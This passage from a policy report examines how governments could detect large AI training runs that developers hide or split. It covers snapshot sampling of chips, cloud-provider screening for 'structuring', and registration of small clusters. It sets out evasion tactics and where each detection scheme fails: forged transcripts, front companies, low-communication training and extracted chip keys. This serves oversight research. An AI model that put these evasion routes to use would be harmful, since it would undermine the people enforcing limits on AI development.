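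The table applies both formulas to a run of 28,000 chip-days. The last column uses one snapshot every ten days, the rate in Shavit's examples.

| Chips used | Length of run | Caught, if every chip logs a snapshot | Caught, at one snapshot per ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 weeks | 87% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 4 weeks | 88% | 86% |
| 4,000 | 1 week | Over 99.99% | 99% |
| 10,000 | About 3 days | 100% | 99.6% |

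The first row shows the opposite tactic, using fewer chips for longer. Each round of inspections is then less likely to pick one of the chips, but the run lasts through ten rounds. Shavit found that stretching a run up to 100 times lowered the chance of detection by less than 5 percent. In the example, the owner waits 40 weeks to lower that chance by about one percentage point.

Disguises that slow training make detection more likely here, because snapshots accumulate over time. If padding or interleaving doubled the chip-time, so that the run occupied 2,000 chips for four weeks, the chance of detection would rise from 88 to 99 percent.

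The number of inspections needed depends on how large the run is compared with the fleet it is hidden in. Shavit considered a run of 10^25 operations, the European threshold, hidden among ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching it within 30 days of the run's end with 90 percent probability would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

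The guarantee applies only to runs at least twice the size of the limit. A snapshot from before the run passed the limit doesn't prove a violation, since the owner could have stopped there. A verifier who wants to enforce a limit of 10^25 operations would have to set the scheme's limit at half that.

### What would break the sampling scheme

Shavit presents the scheme as a design that depends on solving several open problems. The most basic is getting a complete list of chips for the verifier to sample from. If 500 of the hidden run's 1,000 chips were missing from the list, the chance of catching it in the example would fall from 88 to 64 percent. Sampling would never catch a run that used only unlisted chips.

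Shavit would start the list at the factories. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants could make sufficiently advanced chips, so governments could count the chips leaving each plant and make the last known holder responsible for any that go missing. This would do little about the hundreds of thousands of chips that manufacturers had already sold. Many of these lack the security features the logging needs, and governments may not be able to find them.

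The logging software also has to stay in place. An owner with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat the protections that keep the software there, but most physical attacks damage the chip in ways an inspector could find. A tampered chip in the sample is then as incriminating as a snapshot. This check fails if the chipmaker helps the owner by building in a hidden way to switch the logging off, because the chip would look intact.

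Forged transcripts are a harder problem, because researchers have already fooled the best-known method of checking them and nobody has proven any method secure. A cheating owner also has advantages over those researchers, since it knows the true transcript and may be willing to use more computing on the forgery than on the training.

One form of fragmenting is to falsely report a long run as many short ones, each starting from the weights where the previous one ended. Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from random weights that a known formula generates from a short seed, so that the verifier can check them. Honest fine-tuning starts from an existing model, though, so it would need an exception. A sensible one would link each fine-tuning run to the transcript of the model it started from and add up the operations across the linked runs.

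Some chips would be exempt from monitoring because the same hardware is used for climate modelling and other scientific work, and the logging software cannot reliably tell whether a job is training. Until it can, Shavit accepts that the guarantee covers only the chips an owner submits to monitoring. The verifier would need counters, probes or meters to find out what the other chips were doing.

Several owners could also share a run. Suppose ten owners have 10,000 chips each and each contributes 100 of them to the run. If the verifier inspects 20 chips from one owner, it has an 18 percent chance of catching the run. Inspecting 20 chips from every owner raises the chance to 87 percent. Shavit suggests treating all the world's chips as a single fleet to guard against governments that can order their companies to cooperate.

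### Splitting between cloud providers

Heim and colleagues compare a tenant splitting a run to a customer breaking up a bank deposit. They want cloud companies to take on the role that banks have under anti-money-laundering rules, which require banks to keep records, check who their customers are and stop suspicious payments. Seferis and Fist (2026) call this kind of splitting "structuring", the banking term, and argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud companies could detect it.

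They consider runs split in sequence, where each provider receives a partly trained model from the last, and runs split in parallel, where the pieces train at the same time and exchange updates. They also consider training disguised as another kind of job. The detection method has two steps.

In the screening step, each provider compares a job with three thresholds: its total operations, its operations per second and the bandwidth between its machines. A job above all three counts as training, as does any job the customer declares to be training. A job above one or two counts as potential training, and the provider ignores a job below all three. For a legal limit of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest screening at 10^24 to include small pieces of a split run. A job of that size would occupy about 600 H100s for 90 days. To split a 10^26-operation run into pieces below that threshold,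 a customer would need more than 100 of them, and each would also have to stay below the other two thresholds to be ignored.

The second step adds up a customer's flagged jobs over every possible period. Jobs that run one after another always count together, and simultaneous jobs count together if they exchange more than a set amount of data. If the total or the combined speed passes the limit, someone inspects the customer.

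Seferis and Fist argue that a customer can disguise training by adding fake work but cannot reduce the operations, speed or bandwidth that the training needs. The argument is convincing for total operations. It also works for speed, because they set the speed limit so low that a run below it would take three or four years, by which time competitors would have moved ahead. It is much weaker for bandwidth, which low-communication training methods are designed to reduce.

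The weakness matters little in the screening step, where one high figure is enough to flag a job. It matters more when pieces of a run train simultaneously at different providers, because the data they exchange is the evidence that links them. Seferis and Fist reply that an ordinary training run has no reason to send data outside, so even reduced traffic would stand out if it came at regular intervals. They also doubted that methods for reducing traffic would scale, since the experiments they cite used four servers and models of up to a billion weights. Later work has matched ordinary training with a model of nine billion weights. They concede that their method would fail if the pieces could train almost independently, as when a developer trains separate parts of a model at different providers and joins them at the end.

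The low speed limit also catches many honest customers. A run of 10^26 operations spread over three years needs only about 4,900 H100s, so a single job of 5,000 or more would lead to an inspection even if it only served a chatbot. Seferis and Fist accept this because few customers can afford so much computing. Inspectors then have to establish what the chips were doing, which depends on each provider's ability to classify the work on its own machines, for example from the chips' counters. A mistake by one provider can hide the whole run. If a developer divides a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations equally among four providers and one wrongly clears its share as inference, the other three shares add up to 0.9 × 10^26, which is below the 10^26 limit.

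Adding up a customer's computing use across jobs also requires knowing which jobs belong to that customer. Billing records are hard to alter, but Heim and colleagues say that customers can fake much of their identifying information, including names and addresses. A developer that split a run among several front companies would therefore exploit the weakest part of the records. Banks commission intelligence reports on who ultimately owns their high-risk customers, and Heim and colleagues think cloud companies could do the same for the few customers who rent enough chips for a frontier model. Screening at 10^24 operations would bring in many smaller customers, and checking all of them this thoroughly would cost far more.

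Little of this exists yet. According to CNAS (2026), a US security think tank, American cloud companies have no binding obligation to verify their customers or share what they know with the government. The records would also have to cross borders. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign-policy research institute, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was training AI systems on about 2,300 advanced Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre. Carnegie adds that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models on Nvidia chips elsewhere in Southeast Asia. A total that covered only one country's providers would omit such work, though none of these examples involves splitting a run to avoid a threshold. Heim and colleagues expect AI work to move to countries with weaker oversight unless many governments adopt the same rules.

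### Clusters below the registration threshold

Developers that own their chips can avoid cloud companies and divide the chips among small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a modelling study, concludes that a determined developer could train models above existing compute thresholds using only clusters too small to need registration, although doing so would cost considerably more than training in one data centre.

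This conclusion is an extrapolation, because the largest published run of a similar kind used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about 1/200 of 10^26. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact figures very uncertain above 10^26. The study also assumes that the developer has enough good training data and is willing to run the operation for up to two years, which gives investigators more time to find it.

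Proposed registration thresholds differ widely. The rule that US officials proposed under Executive Order 14110 would have covered clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. In 2025, Scher and others proposed an international agreement that would register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Both thresholds are based only on speed, but the size of model that a cluster can train efficiently also depends on its memory, and some chips have a lot of memory for their speed.

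Rahman therefore recommends registering any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory. The memory limit would be 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory that AI chips use. In the model, an evader facing the memory threshold needs about five times as many sites to reach the same model quality, and a run of 10^25 operations costs about half as much again. A standard eight-GPU server has half the threshold memory, so most research groups would not have to register.

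The study also rates other countermeasures. The ratings are Rahman's judgements, not test results.

| Countermeasure | Effect on private evaders | Effect on states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory threshold for registration | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
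| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

The last row appears to contradict Seferis and Fist, who rely on traffic between sites to expose a split run, but the difference is in who collects the evidence. A cloud company knows which machines a customer has rented and can measure the data entering and leaving them. An internet provider sees only encrypted traffic from an address that could belong to anyone, in volumes that don't stand out. Traffic is therefore useful evidence against cloud customers, but much less so against an owner whose sites nobody has identified.

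A chip registry tracks chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips, because few companies make them and many small sites could work as one data centre. Splitting a run makes training less efficient, so the owner needs more chips in total and has to keep the extra ones off the registry too.

Location checks would help keep the registry accurate. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can be at most 300 kilometres away. If many chips stopped replying at once, the verifier would have reason to investigate. Scher and Thiergart warn that an owner who extracted a chip's secret key could answer from somewhere else. Current chips also lack location checks, and manufacturers could add them later only to chips with suitable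 built-in software. An owner could therefore mix older, untracked chips with newer ones for years.

Auditors can check financial and procurement records without monitoring the chips. Even a run split among many small sites needs a great deal of hardware, buildings and staff, so auditors can look for a company whose many modest purchases add up to a large one. Anti-money-laundering investigators look for small deposits in the same way. Rahman expects this to work well against private companies in market economies. A government would be harder to audit because it controls both the buyers and the investigators.

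Using many sites also takes many people to install and maintain the equipment, and any of them might report the run. If each person had an independent 1 percent chance of doing so, the chance of at least one report would be 18 percent for a team of 20 and about 95 percent for a team of 300. The 1 percent is an illustration, and a reward could raise the real figure. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. The Senate has passed a bill that would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports, and Rahman proposes extending the idea to unauthorised training. Such a programme would have much less effect inside a foreign government's project, where staff may have no safe way to report.

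The remaining option for states is short-notice inspections, which the United States and Russia carried out at each other's nuclear sites between 2011 and 2022. Evidence from one site could lead to the others. Training runs that use newer methods can continue when some chips drop out, so Rahman recommends inspecting all suspected sites at the same time.
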